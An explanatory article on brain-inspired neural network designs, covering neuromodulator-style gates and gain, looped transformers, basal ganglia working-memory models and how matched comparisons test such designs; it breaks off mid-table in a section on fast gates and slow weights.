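# Brain-inspired network designs as an alternative to very large AI models

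## Brain organisation, gating and scale

Brain-inspired network designs are artificial neural networks that copy some feature of how an animal's brain is organised, such as its division into regions or the chemical signals that a few small clusters of cells send to the rest. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another, and it learns by adjusting the strengths of their connections. Some researchers hold that a small network with the right organisation could do many different tasks without the data and energy that today's largest AI models need. Designers would build in this organisation before the network learns anything. A feature of the brain's layout or wiring built in at that stage is a *brain-organisation prior*.

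Almost all large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are transformers, and they have become more capable chiefly because developers gave them more parameters, text and computation. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a paper that grew out of a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) compare this approach with the brain. By their figures, training one leading model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. At that rate, a brain would take some 285,000 years to use as much energy as one training run. A child also learns to speak from far less language than a model is trained on, and to recognise dogs from a handful of examples.

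These figures somewhat overstate the brain's advantage. A company trains a model once and then runs copies of it for millions of people, whereas every brain has to learn for itself. Each brain also starts from a layout that evolution produced over an immense number of trials, which the 20-watt figure doesn't account for. Part of the gap also comes from hardware. Ordinary chips keep memory and processing apart and, as Zador and colleagues explain, use far more energy to move data than to do arithmetic, while neurons store and compute in the same place and are mostly inactive. A network with a brain-like layout gets none of these energy savings when it runs on ordinary chips. Zador and colleagues nonetheless think that scaling alone is unlikely to close the gap, though they accept that it may well bring further gains. Sceptics reply that general methods with enough computation have tended to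 beat built-in knowledge.

### Parameters, compute and looped networks

A network's *parameters* are the numbers that it learns, most of them connection strengths, and their count is the usual measure of its size. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). For a transformer with N parameters that reads D tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the standard estimate is

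C ≈ 6 × N × D

When the network processes a token during training, it uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

A *transformer* passes its tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token draw information from the tokens before it, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves, and a further step then transforms each token separately. Each layer usually has its own parameters. A *looped network* applies the same layers several times, so it can refine its answer over more steps without adding parameters. The looped language models in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) repeat only a middle block,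 with separate layers before and after it. With two, four or eight repeats, they have about 61%, 41% or 31% of the parameters of an ordinary transformer of the same width.

Looping saves storage but not arithmetic, because the network has to run the shared layers again on every pass. The looped model in *LoopMTP* (2026) uses 2.49 to 7.05 times as many FLOPs as an ordinary model of the same size, depending on the number of repeats. Looping looks better when compared with an ordinary model that runs the same number of layers. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compared a looped design with standard transformers of 191 million to 3 billion parameters. The looped design had 40–75% as many parameters and reached a lower prediction error after training on the same number of tokens.

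Zador and colleagues count dense feedback connections among the brain's advantages. These connections let the brain process the same input repeatedly, whereas most AI models stack more layers. Engineers can build this repetition into a network without copying the brain's anatomy. So if a brain-inspired network that loops outperforms an ordinary network that does not, the looping alone may be the reason.

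### The cortex and the regions beneath it

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain and carries out much of perception, planning, language and voluntary movement. Regions below it are called *subcortical*. Several of them are small but influence large parts of the cortex, which is the property most relevant to network design.

The thalamus, a paired structure near the centre of the brain, relays signals from the senses to the cortex. It also has nuclei (clusters of neurons) that relay signals from the cortex to other cortical areas or to the basal ganglia. *When the central integrator disintegrates*, a review of the thalamus in cognition and dementia, stresses that its internal circuits modulate and combine these signals as well as pass them on. The thalamic "core" cells described in *Thalamocortical contributions to cognitive task activity* target particular cortical areas,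 while "matrix" cells spread their connections over many.

The basal ganglia are a group of nuclei deep in the brain that form a loop with the cortex. Signals run from the cortex to the striatum, the main input nucleus, then through the output nuclei and the thalamus back to the cortex. The output neurons inhibit their targets and fire steadily, at about 30 spikes a second in rodents and 60 in primates. On the usual view, this firing acts as a brake, and a pause in it releases an action. In rats, the 2.8 million neurons of one striatum converge on only about 30,000 output neurons. Humphries (2025), in *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*, doubts that so few on/off brakes could perform all the functions neuroscientists ascribe to the basal ganglia, which include choosing actions, estimating durations and routing signals. Output neurons are also often reported to fire faster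 during behaviour, which a pure brake would not need. He proposes that each neuron's firing rate sets the strength of a fixed pattern of inhibition across many targets, making the output graded rather than simply on or off.

The hypothalamus takes up about 4 cubic centimetres, or 0.3% of the adult brain, according to *Deep brain stimulation of the hypothalamic region*. *Behavioral change* lists hunger, thirst, body temperature, the sleep cycle, hormone release and the stress response among its functions. The hypothalamus provides a clear biological example of an internal state switching a behaviour while the circuits stay the same. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (Cao, Ammari and colleagues, 2025) traces how hunger and the stage of the oestrous cycle in female mice converge on neurons in the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, and alter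 how the animals treat infants.

The brainstem lies below these structures and joins the brain to the spinal cord. It controls some of the fastest reflexes, such as the one that steadies the eyes when the head turns. That reflex takes about 10 milliseconds, too little time for the cortex to take part. The brainstem also contains several of the nuclei that produce neuromodulators.

### What the neuromodulators are thought to signal

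A *neuromodulator* is a chemical that changes how large numbers of neurons respond and learn at the same time, whereas an ordinary transmitter carries a signal from one neuron to the next. Very few cells release neuromodulators. Su, Kosillo and colleagues counted about 1,500 noradrenaline neurons in the mouse locus coeruleus, the nucleus that supplies noradrenaline to most of the central nervous system (*Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, 2026). The table pairs four neuromodulators with their conventional functions. Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues consider these pairings a simplification (*Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks*, 2025).

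| Neuromodulator | Main source | Conventional function |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Substantia nigra and ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain | Learning from reward |
| Noradrenaline | Locus coeruleus, in the brainstem | Arousal; separating signal from noise |
| Serotonin | Raphe nuclei, in the brainstem | Assessing costs |
| Acetylcholine | Nucleus basalis, in the basal forebrain | Attention |

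Dopamine has the best-supported role. The hypothesis is that it signals a reward prediction error, the difference between what an animal expected and what it got. In the usual mathematical form,

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received, V is the total future reward expected from a situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Recordings from monkeys in the 1990s fitted this closely. Most of the dopamine neurons fired more at an unexpected reward, less when an expected one failed to come, and no differently when a reward arrived on cue. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, rank the result among the most replicated in neuroscience, and then go through the exceptions. Dopamine neurons with different targets behave differently, and many show no such pattern. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in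 *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that in rats dopamine release also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no reward value at all.

The other pairings are less well supported. Su and colleagues showed that individual noradrenaline neurons mostly serve one part of the nervous system, and that those projecting to the cortex respond to reward prediction errors, a role usually attributed to dopamine. Priestley, Mahmoodi and colleagues (2026) write in *Activity in human dorsal raphe nucleus signals changes in behavioural policy* that there is "little consensus" about the behavioural function of the main serotonin nucleus. Their brain scans of 27 people linked it to changes of mind about which rewards were worth pursuing. Acetylcholine strengthens the signals that reach the sensory cortex from the thalamus and weakens those from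 within the cortex. This effect, reviewed in *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention*, fits a role in attention. Yet *Acetylcholine modulates prefrontal outcome coding during threat learning under uncertainty* cites evidence that all four chemicals help set how fast an animal learns when a surprise could be either noise or a real change in its surroundings.

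Mei and colleagues conclude that several neuromodulators usually act together on a single task, and that they alter one another's release. A designer who labels a module "dopamine" or "serotonin" has picked one of several functions proposed for that neuromodulator, and the list of functions is disputed.

### Gates, gain and forgetting

What engineers take from all this is often a single multiplication. A *gate* is a number that multiplies a signal inside a network and so lets it through, weakens it or blocks it. For one unit,

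y = g × f(Wx + b)

A gated unit outputs g × f(Wx + b), where x is the list of input numbers, W holds the connection strengths, b is an adjustable offset, f is a fixed function that shapes the response, and g is the gate, between 0 and 1. If f(Wx + b) is 0.8, the unit outputs 0.8 when the gate is 1, 0.4 when it is 0.5, and 0 when it is 0. With a different g for each unit, one set of connections can act as many different networks.

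*Gain* is how steeply a unit's output rises with its input. It is the factor k inside the function f(k(Wx + b)). With the common S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, inputs of −1 and +1 give outputs of 0.27 and 0.73 at a gain of 1. At a gain of 5, the same inputs give 0.01 and 0.99, so the unit is nearly a switch. At a gain of 0, the output stays at 0.5 whatever the input, so the unit is not silenced.

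Gates are a natural remedy for *forgetting*, the loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on a new one. As Mei and colleagues explain, training on the new task overwrites the connection strengths that the old one depended on. Lack of capacity is not the cause. A closed gate prevents this overwriting in the unit behind it. When g is 0, changing W or b cannot affect y, so training leaves them unchanged. However, a unit closed off from the new task also cannot contribute what it has learned to that task.

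To set its gates, a gating module also needs a *task signal*, which is information about the current task or context. The designer may supply this signal as a label, or the network may infer it from what it observes. Animals get no such label, so a network that receives one avoids a large part of the problem they must solve.

### Inspired by the brain, and better because of it

Accounts of brain-inspired networks often conflate three claims: that the brain inspired the design, that the design works, and that it works because of its brain-like part. The first claim concerns only where the idea came from, and it is easy to meet. The transformer meets it too, since Zador and colleagues trace its attention mechanism to the way the cortex allocates its resources. Test scores can show whether a network works, but an experiment on the brain-like part is needed to show that it is responsible for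 those scores.

One such experiment is an *ablation*, which removes or replaces one part of a system to find out what it contributes. Cutting a module out of a trained network may only show that the rest had come to depend on it, and a network trained without the module from the start might have done just as well. Removal also takes away parameters and computation, so a lower score may reflect the network's smaller size. A more informative test replaces the module with an ordinary component of equal size and retrains the network.

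A *matched comparison* gives two designs the same data and the same parameter count or compute, so that any difference in results can be attributed to the design. Matching takes work, as an example in *SMELT* (2026) shows. It starts with a 12-layer transformer and runs the middle six layers twice, for a total of 18 layer executions. To offset the extra computation, the researchers narrowed the looped model's layers from 1,280 to 1,056 units, then adjusted the design further to keep its size. The two models were within 2.9% of each other in FLOPs per token, 0.4% in parameters and 4% in the memory needed for earlier text.

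### Meanings of "efficient" and "general"

A network can be efficient in parameters, data, compute or energy without being efficient in the others. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) compared three kinds of transformer and found that their ranking reversed depending on the measure of efficiency. A looped model did well for its parameter count but poorly for its FLOPs, while a model that splits its layers into many "experts" and runs only a few of them per token did the opposite. The memory saved by looping is also largely lost in training, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results of every pass. Dehghani and colleagues also note that comparisons are commonly called fair when the models match only in parameter count, though one may run far slower than the other.

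Data efficiency, or how many examples a network needs, is a separate matter, and energy use depends on the chip as much as on the design. Comparing brain-inspired or ordinary networks with the brain in FLOPs is even harder, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ widely. Brain-inspired designs also have to compete with ordinary models that keep getting cheaper for a given level of ability.

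"General" stretches at least as far. In its modest sense it means that one network performs several tasks on which it has trained. Mei and colleagues write the goal of such multi-task learning as finding the parameters θ that minimise a weighted sum of the errors on all N tasks,

λ₁L₁(θ) + λ₂L₂(θ) + … + λ_N L_N(θ)

where each L is the error on one task and each λ is the weight given to it. If the tasks come mixed together, forgetting hardly arises; if they come one after another, it becomes the main difficulty. A more demanding sense is the ability to learn a new task quickly from what the network already knows, which researchers call transfer learning. The most demanding is open-ended work, in which people bring requests that no designer listed in advance, as they do with large language models every day. A network that handles twenty trained tasks with one small set of parameters has solved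 a real problem, but its scores on those twenty are poor evidence that it could learn a twenty-first from a few examples, let alone write a program on request.

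## Networks controlled by an artificial neuromodulator

One way to imitate neuromodulation is to add a module that sends a few numbers to the rest of the network. These numbers change how steeply each unit responds, how easily it fires, or whether it takes part. This changes the network's behavior without changing its connection strengths. The idea comes from experiments on animals, notably lobsters and crabs, in which neuromodulators alter the rhythm of a small circuit without rewiring it. The artificial networks described here are also small, most with between ten and a few hundred units.

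### How a few numbers change a fixed network

Consider a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It fires when

g × (x₁ + x₂ + m − 1.5) > 0

where g is the gain and m moves the threshold. The table gives the value of the left-hand side for four settings of g and m. The unit fires wherever the value is positive.

| g | m | Both inputs off | One input on | Both inputs on | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
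| 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | AND |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | OR |
| −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | NAND |
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | NOR |

AND requires both inputs to be on, while OR requires at least one. NAND and NOR are their opposites. When the gain g is positive, raising m makes the unit fire more easily, and switching to a negative gain reverses all its outputs. When g is 0, the unit never fires, so a zero gain acts here as a closed gate. Only the sign of g matters in this all-or-nothing unit, but its size also matters in units with graded outputs.

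No setting of g and m produces XOR, the function that is on when exactly one input is on. As more inputs come on, the value in the table either rises or falls steadily, so it cannot be positive in the middle column and negative on both sides. XOR requires either more units or a unit whose response rises and then falls.

The two numbers also differ in how much they add to an ordinary network. The formula treats m like a third input, so a plain unit that receives the task signal as an extra input can switch between AND and OR. A single unit does need the multiplication to switch between AND and NAND, but three plain units can do it without. Let c be 0 when the task is AND and 1 when it is NAND, and let s = x₁ + x₂ + 2c. One unit fires when s is above 1.5 and another when s is above 3.5. The third fires when the first is on and the second is off, which gives the right answer in all eight cases.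 Multiplication therefore saves units here, but it does not let a network compute anything that a plain network cannot.

A short list of numbers can control a large network if each unit has its own sensitivity to them. Vecoven, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Introducing neuromodulation in deep neural networks to learn adaptive behaviours*, gave each unit the output

f((z · a) × x + z · b)

where x is the unit's weighted input and z is the list of modulating numbers, which all units share. The lists a and b are the unit's own learned sensitivities, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose that z has two entries, and that a is (1, 0) for one unit and (0, −1) for another. When z is (1, 1), the units have gains of 1 and −1. When z changes to (0, 1), the first unit stops responding to its input and the second carries on as before.

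This method needs few parameters. If z has ten entries, a layer of 1,000 units needs 20,000 sensitivities, whereas there are a million connections between two such layers. Vecoven and colleagues point out that a module that controlled every connection separately would grow with the number of connections.

### Adapting to a hidden change

In the design of Vecoven and colleagues, the network receives no label for the current task. The main network receives only the present situation as input. The modulating network receives the record of past situations, actions and rewards, and must use it to compute the signal it sends to the main network. It is a *recurrent network*, meaning that its units pass signals back to one another over time, which gives it a memory. Vecoven and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary recurrent network that received the same information, had the same number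 of recurrent units, and had a parameter count within 2% of the design's.

The researchers trained both designs on three simple games. In the first, the player tries to hit a target on a line but sees its position shifted by a hidden amount that stays fixed for the whole episode. A hit earns 10 points, and a miss loses as many points as its distance from the target. In the second, the player steers towards a target through wind from an unknown direction. In the third, the player has to discover which of two targets adds 100 points and which subtracts 50.

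Over 15 training runs per game, the modulated network on average learned faster and ended with higher scores, and its results varied less between runs. On the first game it averaged 4,534 points, about 97% of the 4,679 expected from perfect play. Perfect play is not hard in this game, however, because each miss reveals the distance to the target but not the side, so two attempts are always enough to work out the hidden shift.

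A further experiment on the third game showed that the network adapts through the modulating signal. When the researchers froze the signal after the network had found the good target, the network kept heading there, though it became slightly worse at avoiding the bad one. They then swapped the targets. With the signal still frozen, the network went to the wrong target every time, but it corrected itself once they unfroze the signal. In the first game, the gains of some units changed from positive to negative as the hidden shift varied, just as in the step from AND to NAND.

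Two details weaken the case for the brain-like part. When the main network had no hidden layer (no layer between its input and its output), the ordinary recurrent network did equally well on the first game. In the second and third games, the modulating network was also much larger than the main network it controlled. According to the layer sizes in the preprint, *Introducing Neuromodulation in Deep Neural Networks to Learn Adaptive Behaviours* (2018), the modulating network had 220 units, while the main network had 40 hidden units and one output. In the brain, by contrast, a few thousand modulating cells influence millions of others.

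### Several behaviours from the same connections

Other researchers set the modulating numbers themselves and asked how many behaviours one network could produce. Tsuda, Pate and colleagues (2022), in *Neuromodulators generate multiple context-relevant behaviors in a recurrent neural network*, used a recurrent network of 200 units, of which 80% excited the units they connected to and 20% inhibited them. In each trial the network received either a pulse or nothing. Without the modulator, it had to output +1 for a pulse and 0 for no pulse. With the modulator, it had to output 0 for a pulse and −1 for no pulse. A fixed network with no further information cannot do both, because the inputs are identical in the two conditions.

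The modulator in this study is a single number that multiplies the connections between units, for example by 0.5. Suppose a unit receives an excitation of 10 and an inhibition of 8, for a net signal of 2. If every connection doubles in strength, the net signal becomes 4, although the ratio between excitation and inhibition has not changed. The altered signal then travels through the network and changes other units, so multiplying every connection by the same factor does more than make the output larger or smaller. Every amplifying factor the researchers tried gave perfect scores. Weakening the connections only slightly, or by a factor of 100, worked less well.

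The number of behaviours this mechanism can support depends on how finely it can target the network. Two inputs and three possible answers allow nine behaviours. Tsuda and colleagues assigned a separate tenth of the network to each behaviour and strengthened only that tenth's connections. About four in five of the networks trained this way learned all nine. They then tried the simplest picture of a neuromodulator, a single factor for the whole network, with a different value for each behaviour. All five networks learned three behaviours, but none of five learned four.

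The artificial neuromodulator worked well for adjusting a network's behaviour between two extremes. Fruit flies respond to weaker sugar solutions when they are hungry, and dopamine controls this change. Tsuda and colleagues trained ten networks to imitate well-fed flies at a neuromodulation factor of 1 and flies starved for two days at a factor of 5. At a factor of 3, which was not used in training, the networks' responses closely resembled those of flies starved for one day. The networks generalised, but only to the range between two behaviours they had already learned.

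Claret, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection*, applied the idea to the four logic functions in the worked example and to XOR. Their network has two inputs, about ten hidden units and one output. Four numbers control it, named after dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine, though the researchers state that the names carry no physiological meaning. Each hidden unit combines the first three numbers, according to its own sensitivities, into a single value p, and its output is

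f((g + 5p) × h + 5p) × σ(p)

where h is the unit's weighted input, g is its basic gain and σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. The value p thus changes the gain, the threshold and the gate together. The fourth number can flip the network's final answer, which turns AND into NAND and OR into NOR.

The researchers chose the numbers by hand. The first three are 0.10, 0.90 and 0.10 for AND, for example, and all 0.50 for OR. They then used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly mutates networks and keeps the better ones, to find connections and sensitivities that worked for all five functions at once. All 30 runs succeeded, half of them within 14 generations.

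However, the researchers changed both the modulating numbers and the response function f between tasks. They used a sine wave for XOR. For the other four tasks, they used tanh, an S-shaped curve that only ever rises. They tested the effects of the modulating numbers and the response function separately.

| Response function | Modulating numbers | Runs that solved all five |
|---|---|---|
| Sine for XOR, tanh for the rest | Different for each function | All |
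| Sine for XOR, tanh for the rest | The same for every function | None |
| Tanh throughout | Different for each function | None |
| Sine throughout | Different for each function | All |

The networks therefore needed the modulating numbers, but they did not need to switch response functions as long as every unit used one that rises and falls. With tanh throughout, the evolved networks always got three of the four XOR cases right, much like the single unit in the worked example. But ten units can combine to produce XOR even with tanh. When Claret and colleagues replaced evolution with gradient descent, the standard method of calculating how each connection should change to reduce the error, a modulated network with tanh throughout learned all five functions in every run at the better of two learning rates. The obstacle was the evolutionary search, which most engineers would not use for this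 task.

The network could not learn many more tasks. Adding XNOR, the opposite of XOR, caused no difficulty, but the original single-layer design failed in every run with seven, eight or ten functions, even though only sixteen logic functions of two inputs exist. A version with two hidden layers learned eight functions in every run, but ten in at most half of the runs. Only one of ten randomly drawn sets of modulating numbers allowed the network to solve every task. On a different kind of problem, fitting three smooth curves, a network using tanh throughout succeeded in every run, while the switched design succeeded in 43% of runs and a network using sine throughout in 7%. A designer therefore has to know something about the tasks in advance to set up such a network well.

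### Learning a new task through the modulator

A modulating module would be more valuable if it could direct an existing network to a task that the network had never practised. Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*. Their main network has up to 100 units, and its connections are a sum of fixed patterns:

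W = s₁P₁ + s₂P₂ + … + s_K P_K

Each P is a table of connection strengths, and each s is a number between 0 and 1 that a smaller recurrent network sets from moment to moment. Unlike in the experiments of Tsuda and colleagues, the network here learns both what the modulator affects and how it should vary over time.

In a simplified version of the network, without inputs and with straight-line responses, the effect of each s is easy to calculate. Activity in pattern k fades with a time constant of

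τ / (1 − s_k)

where τ is the network's basic time constant. If s_k is 0, the activity fades at the normal rate. At 0.9 it lasts ten times as long, and at 1 it does not fade at all. The modulator can therefore decide what the network holds in memory and for how long.

The main experiment used four tasks in which the network receives an angle and later has to respond with a direction. In two of them, the angle is shown until the response is due, and in the other two it disappears and the network must remember it. Within each pair, the correct response is the angle itself in one task and the opposite direction in the other. Only the modulating part, which had 20 units, received a label identifying the current task. The researchers trained the network on three tasks and then froze the main part. They retrained only the modulating part for the fourth task, which required the opposite of a remembered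 angle.

The comparison network had no modulation but the same number of parameters, and its input connections were retrained. Both networks learned the first three tasks. On the fourth, the modulated network reached high accuracy more consistently, although the unmodulated one had more parameters to retrain. This is the best evidence in the group for reusing fixed connections. However, the fourth task combined two skills the network had already learned, remembering an angle and reporting an opposite one.

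The result was similar on a timing task, in which the network had to measure the interval between two signals and later reproduce it. A main network of 100 units with 5 modulating units made smaller errors than an unmodulated network of 106 units, both on the four trained intervals and on longer and shorter ones. Performance fell when Costacurta and colleagues held any one of the three modulating numbers near its starting value, and for one of the three, the network could no longer adjust its speed. The comparison with the 106-unit network is stronger evidence for the design than these drops in performance.

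The third test required the network to read a position number followed by 25 integers, then report the integer at that position. The modulated network succeeded, while ordinary recurrent networks with the same number of parameters largely failed. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network introduced in 1997 that uses learned gates, also succeeded. Costacurta and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an LSTM can reproduce the behaviour of their modulated network. Engineers had thus arrived at much the same mechanism with little influence from neuromodulation, and multiplicative gates are also common in today's large models.

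### The same signal as an ordinary input

A plain network can also receive the task signal as an extra input. The table shows how each study handled this comparison, and the number and kind of tasks it used.

| Study | Who supplied the task signal | Tasks | Plain network with the same information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vecoven and colleagues | The network inferred it from rewards | Three games, each trained separately | Usually learned more slowly and scored lower; equal in one test |
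| Tsuda and colleagues | The researchers | Up to nine sets of answers to two inputs | Solved the two-behaviour task |
| Costacurta and colleagues | The researchers, as a label | Four variations on reporting an angle | Learned the first three; less reliable on the fourth |
| Claret and colleagues | The researchers, as hand-set numbers | Five or six logic functions | Solved all five, in an equivalent form |

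In the most direct test, Tsuda and colleagues gave a plain recurrent network a cue that indicated which behaviour was wanted, and it learned the task. They stress that modulation is a separate biological mechanism, and say that solving the task is not the point of their model. They also report that modulated networks resist noise better. When they added random noise to the inputs, networks with a brief cue made errors sooner than modulated networks did. Networks whose cue stayed on throughout the trial did not make errors sooner, but their internal activity was still more variable when there was no other input. The test somewhat favoured the modulated networks, because the noise affected every input channel, including the cue, but not the modulating factor.

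The logic-function study contains a similar comparison, though Claret and colleagues do not present it as one. They tested the gain, the threshold shift and the gate separately. A network with only the threshold shift adds a weighted sum of the modulating numbers to each unit's input, which is the same calculation as feeding those numbers in as extra inputs. This version still had the flipped output and the switched response function, and it solved all five two-input functions in every run, as did the gain and the gate alone. With three inputs, the threshold shift, which is the least brain-like of the three mechanisms, again succeeded in every run, but gain alone succeeded in only 63% of runs.

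*Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics* (2024) describes a recurrent network that combines the two routes. The context signal both rescales the connections and adds to each unit's input, and a separate coefficient sets the strength of each effect. Setting either coefficient to zero leaves only the other effect, so researchers can compare the two within a single model.

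A plain network with an extra input is usually enough for a few related tasks that are reliably labelled. Modulation has sped up learning and helped networks reuse frozen connections, but both results come from small networks. None of the four studies tested one network on tasks as different as recognising images and controlling a robot, which would make it much harder for the tasks to share connections. Three of the four also relied on people to identify the current task. Networks that infer the task themselves need a more capable module, as the large modulating network of Vecoven and colleagues suggests.

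### Effects on learning and memory

Neuromodulators in the brain also control how much connections change, the best-known case being dopamine's role in learning from reward. *Backpropamine* (2020) builds this into a network that keeps adjusting some of its connections after training. At each moment the adjustable part of a connection changes by

M × (sender's activity a moment ago) × (receiver's activity now)

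within fixed limits. The network produces M itself. When M is 0 the connection stays as it is, and a large M makes it change quickly, so the network can learn when to learn.

*Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) uses a gain modelled on noradrenaline to reduce the *stability gap*, a sharp but temporary drop in performance on older tasks that often occurs when a network starts to learn a new one. The gap appears even when the network continues to train on all the old data along with the new. It arises because the training method takes a poor path from the old solution to the new one, so it is not forgetting in the usual sense. Even a temporary drop matters if people are using the system while it learns.

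In their method, the strength that a connection actually has in the network is g × w, where w is the learned weight and g is the gain of the receiving unit. The gain follows the rule

g(next) = γ g(now) + (1 − γ) g₀ + η H

where g₀ is the resting gain, H measures surprise, η sets how strongly the gain reacts, and γ, a number below 1, sets how slowly it returns to rest. The researchers calculate surprise from how strongly the network's error depends on the gain. If γ is 0.9, half of any increase disappears in about seven steps. No one has to announce that the task has changed, because the network's own errors raise the gain.

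A higher gain also speeds up learning, because it multiplies both the change in w during training and w itself when the network uses the connection. At a gain of 1.5, one training step therefore changes the actual connection strength 2.25 times as much as at a gain of 1. An ordinary training method could also take larger steps by raising its learning rate after a surprise, but this would not temporarily rescale the connections while the network is running. Switching tasks otherwise sharply raises the error's sensitivity to small changes, and Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues found that the rescaling dampens this rise.

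They tested the method on standard collections of handwritten digits and photographs and compared it with three common training methods: plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. The modulated gain reduced the stability gaps, and overall accuracy remained competitive. All the main tests assumed the old data were still available. Without those data, the method would need a separate remedy for forgetting, and the researchers present it as a complement to such remedies.

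Gating can also change how a network recalls stored patterns. An associative memory stores patterns in its connections. Given an incomplete or noisy version of one, it moves step by step towards the original. The classical version fails abruptly when it stores too many patterns. In the form that Goto, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2025) studied in *Neuromodulation—inspired gated associative memory networks*, the limit is about 0.13 patterns per neuron, or some 130 patterns for 1,000 neurons. Above the limit, the network still approaches the right pattern but then drifts away from it.

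Goto and colleagues gave every neuron a gate that controls how fast its activity can change. The other neurons open and close this gate through random connections that need no training, and the network receives no task signal. When the gate closes completely, the neuron keeps its current state. In simulations with 1,000 neurons, gates that were either fully open or fully closed stopped the drift, so the network stayed near the right pattern well beyond the usual limit, while partly closed gates only delayed the drift.

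The mechanism only loosely resembles the brain's neuromodulators, because it uses 1,000 separate gates, whereas the brain sends a few signals to many neurons. Below its limit, a classical associative memory settles on almost exactly the stored pattern from any cue that is close enough, but when the gated network operates beyond that limit, its final state depends on the cue, so a poorer cue produces a less accurate memory.

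## Networks that infer the task and gate themselves

Most of the networks described so far received their task signal from a person. Animals have to infer it, and many neuroscientists think the loops connecting the cortex to the basal ganglia and the thalamus help them do so. Most designs modelled on these loops contain a gating module that learns from rewards or errors, without a label for the current task. The gates control what the cortex-like part of the network does, but they do not make decisions themselves.

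### The basal ganglia as a switch for working memory

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it. It requires a network to keep some items unchanged despite distractions, but replace others immediately. The 1-2-AX test requires both. A person sees a series of digits and letters. If the latest digit was 1, the person has to respond to an X that follows an A. If it was 2, the person has to respond to a Y that follows a B. In the series 1, B, Y, A, X, 2, A, X, B, Y, only the first X and the last Y call for a response. The person has to keep the latest digit in memory while the letters change.

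In *Making Working Memory Work* (2006), Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank gave the job of updating this memory to a model of the basal ganglia. Their prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that holds goals and rules, consists of separate patches, each with its own loop. "Go" units in the striatum silence the loop's output neurons. This frees the thalamus to excite the patch, which then takes in new content. "NoGo" units keep the output neurons firing, so the patch holds on to what it has. In simplified form,

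m(next) = u × x + (1 − u) × m(now)

where m is the content of a patch, x is the new input, and u is 1 for Go and 0 for NoGo. No one tells the model when to update. A dopamine-like signal strengthens the Go units whose updates led to correct responses, and in this way the model learns to keep the digit in one patch and the letters in another.

A switch like this needs a separate channel for every patch, and the basal ganglia have few channels. One output nucleus in the mouse has about 12,000 neurons. Humphries estimates that the regions receiving its signals, which include parts of the thalamus, contain 13 to 154 times as many. The lower figure counts only the share of each region that the nucleus's fibres reach. He proposes that each output neuron scales a fixed pattern of inhibition. For example, suppose one output neuron inhibits targets A, B and C with strengths 1, 0.5 and 0, and another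 inhibits them with strengths 0, 0.5 and 1. When both fire at 30 spikes a second, every target receives 30 units of inhibition. When the rates change to 10 and 50, the targets receive 10, 30 and 50.

The number of possible patterns grows very fast with the number of output neurons. If each of 100 output neurons can fire below, at or above its resting rate, they have more than 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible combinations. But two neurons cannot set three targets independently; in the example, B always receives the average of what A and C receive. Every pattern is a mixture of the fixed ones, so a small gating module can control a large network only if those fixed patterns suit the tasks. The same limit applies to artificial neuromodulators that control many units with a short list of numbers.

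### Fast gates and slow weights

A gating module that receives no label needs some other evidence of a change of task, and the most readily available evidence is a sudden rise in errors. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, analysed a network simple enough to show mathematically how errors can set the gates. With two modules, its output is

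y = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are the modules' tables of connection strengths, and c₁ and c₂ are their gates. The network practises one task for a while, then another, then the first again, and nothing announces the switches. Gradient descent adjusts both the weights and the gates to reduce the error. The gates differ from the weights in three ways: they change faster, a penalty discourages negative values, and another penalty keeps their sum close to 1.

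For two tasks, the researchers reduced each module to a pair of numbers, w, that measure how far it performs task 1 and task 2. A module that performs only task 1 has w = (1, 0). Let e be the target minus the output, in the same two-number form. Leaving out the penalties, the weights and gate of each module then change at the rates

(c × e) / τ_w for the weights

(w · e) / τ_c for the gate

where τ_w and τ_c set how slowly each of them changes, and the dot again sums the products of matching entries. The weights therefore learn in proportion to how open their gate is. The gate moves in proportion to how well its module's weights match the error.

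The table gives a worked example for three states of the network just after a switch from task 1 to task 2, when the target becomes (0, 1).

| State of the modules | w for module 1 | w for module 2 | Gates before the switch | Error | Push on gate 1 | Push on gate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised but weak | (0.1, 0) | (0, 0.1) | 1 and 0 | (−0.1, 1) | −0.01 | 0.1 |
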